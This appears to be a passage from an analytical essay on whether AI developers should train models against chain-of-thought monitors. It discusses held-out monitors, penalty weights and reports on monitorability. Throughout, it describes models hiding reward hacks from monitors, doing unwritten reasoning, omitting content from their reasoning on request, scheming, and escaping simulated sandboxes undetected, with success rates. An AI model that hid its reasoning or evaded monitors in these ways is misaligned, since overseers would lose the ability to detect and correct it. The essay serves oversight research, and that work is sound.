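Competition can remove much of the benefit of such restraint. Frankel and Kartik observe that a single college gains little by underusing test scores, because students will still study for the test if other colleges rely on it. An AI developer is in a better position, since its model is trained on its own scoring rule, not its rivals'. This supports Mowshowitz's view that restraint can be in a firm's own interest.

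Frankel and Kartik's model supports restraint but not a complete ban, because the best weight is always above zero, though it approaches zero as manipulation gets easier. If m were 10 instead of 1, the best weight would be about 0.16, and using it would reduce the error only to 0.77. The best weight for developers to use therefore depends on how easily a model can manipulate its reasoning. An agent can easily leave out a sentence about skipping tests, but in Anthropic's experiment, designing a subtle backdoor without writing down the plan was too hard for Sonnet 3.7. On this argument, a penalty is most dangerous for simple misbehaviour that a model may mention but doesn't need to write down.

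The model also assumes that manipulation grows in proportion to the weight, because each further step is harder for the manipulator. Training may not work that way. In the earlier example of hacks and penalties, a penalty of 1 made the ratio of silent to stated hacks grow 18-fold every round. With a penalty of 0.1, the ratio would grow only about 9% a round, but it would still increase a thousandfold after about 77 rounds, instead of three. A lighter penalty mostly delays the problem unless training stops in time. This favours limiting how many choices a monitor may influence over limiting how strongly it may influence them.

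Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as pure gaming, but a penalty can also improve a model's behavior, as OpenAI's did at first. They note that a decision-maker who also wants to encourage effort should give the data more weight. However, the search engine in their example uses the data only to rank sites. A developer also needs its model's reasoning to investigate incidents and decide whether to release the model, which is a reason to give that reasoning less weight in training.

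They also suggest relying less on the data that is easiest to manipulate. For a developer, that means training more on what an agent did to the files than on what it wrote about them.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training against some monitors and keeping others, with different blind spots, only for evaluation. The aim is to get the benefits of training against monitors without losing the ability to check the result. The essay argues that training on imperfect measures, such as another model's rating of an answer, has worked fairly well so far, but that a monitor becomes much less useful for checking a model once that monitor has been used in training.

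In the previous example, 100 of every 1,000 models are misaligned after training against the first detector. Suppose the developer has kept a second detector of the same quality out of training. If training hasn't affected this detector, it passes ten of the misaligned models and 855 of the aligned ones, so about 1.2% of the models that pass are misaligned. The developer could reach nearly the same figure, 1.1%, by never training on either detector and discarding every model that fails one of them, provided the detectors' errors are independent. But it would have to train about 2.2 models for each one it kept, compared with 1.2 when it trains against the first detector.

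The benefit shrinks or disappears if the detectors fail together. If training against the first detector also teaches half of the misaligned models to pass the second as often as aligned ones do, about 5.8% of the models that pass both are misaligned. If it teaches all of them to do so, the figure returns to 10%. In FAR.AI's study, general deception probes failed together after ordinary training, which is a reason not to assume that detectors fail independently. A developer could test for this by training a test model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

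The essay argues that evading several strong and varied monitors at once may be harder than behaving well. One piece of evidence is Josh Levy's comment that the monitor in OpenAI's 2025 experiment could not see the agent's edits, so the agent only had to clean up its reasoning to escape the penalty. If the monitor had also seen the edits, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places. That is plausible for the hacks in that experiment, which were easy to see in the code, but monitoring edits helps less when the cheating is hard to recognise from the actions alone.

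The essay also recommends responses that teach a model more than a penalty would. For example, when a monitor detects that a model has misbehaved, another model could describe the misbehaviour in general terms and extract a principle, which the developer could then train the first model to follow. The author expects this to produce less concealment than penalising each instance, but cites no experiment comparing the two.

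Commenters mostly defended the need for a held-out monitor. One called it a standard requirement throughout machine learning, because a developer without one can't tell good behaviour from hidden bad behaviour. Another thought written reasoning was the best candidate and that developers should avoid training on anything similar. The author replied that parents rarely refuse to teach a child good behaviour in order to keep a fair test of it, but conceded that the analogy was imperfect. The analogy is weak because parents see their children in many situations they never use for teaching, and those situations work as a held-out test.

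A commenter also worried that developers would gradually use up the signal on ordinary product problems and then lack it when a model was scheming (working against them while pretending to cooperate). The essay is similarly more open to training away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, and says a developer that catches a model scheming should probably not release it at all.

A monitor kept out of the training score can still become less informative over time. If a developer tests ten versions of a model on a held-out monitor and releases the one that looks best, it has applied up to 3.3 bits of selection, and staff who see the results will change what they try next. MacDermott acknowledges that developers can overfit to such a check, though in practice much less than to a training score. A developer could therefore use one held-out monitor to compare versions during development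 and save another for a single test before release.

### What a training ban gives up

A developer under a training ban still knows everything its monitor found, unlike a jury, which never hears excluded evidence. The developer loses only one way to correct the model, which is training on those findings. That loss mattered in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, where the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised one.

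The loss is smaller when other corrections work. One such correction, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. Developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns to associate it with the request instead of adopting it as a habit. According to the essay, this works without anyone labelling which attempts were hacks, though it may increase hacking during training.

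The ban's benefit depends partly on how long written reasoning will stay informative if it isn't penalized. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum predicted in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models would still need written text for long sequences of reasoning in the near future. That March, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and became worse at it with more post-training and longer thinking.

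Later evidence was less reassuring. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and that some changes to a model's architecture help it reason more without writing it out. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models built on better text predictors consistently do more unwritten reasoning. The ban can do little about these causes, because developers will not stop improving text prediction to keep reasoning visible.

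The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published measurements in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

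AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this without being told to.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test provides little direct evidence about written reasoning, but if monitoring actions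 alone is becoming less reliable, developers have more reason to protect any reasoning that still helps.

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it, and says that the company has no promising backup. The prediction is plausible, but the claim about backups looks too strong. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, AI investigators and people.

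If written reasoning will soon stop being useful anyway, that could be a reason to train on it while it still works, but only if the damage from a penalty passes to later models. If it doesn't, the usefulness of later models' reasoning is irrelevant, and the developer only has to compare the correction it would gain in this model with the evidence it would lose about this model.

If the damage is permanent, the signal's lifespan matters. Suppose each new generation of models has a 90% chance of reasoning as informatively as the one before, and the signal never recovers once it fails. A penalty that permanently ruined the signal would then destroy an expected ten generations of evidence, counting the current one. If the chance were only 50%, it would destroy two. The number can't fall below one, because the developer still needs the current model's reasoning to check that model. *Monitorability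 Is Trainable* gives some hope of repairing the damage, since its method also restored some monitorability to a model trained against a monitor.

Monitoring also becomes less useful for training as models write less about their cheating. A monitor can penalise only the hacks it detects, so more hacks earn their full reward. Developers could reasonably relax the ban for a particular kind of misbehaviour once tests show that the models' reasoning no longer reveals it, but by then they would gain little from doing so.
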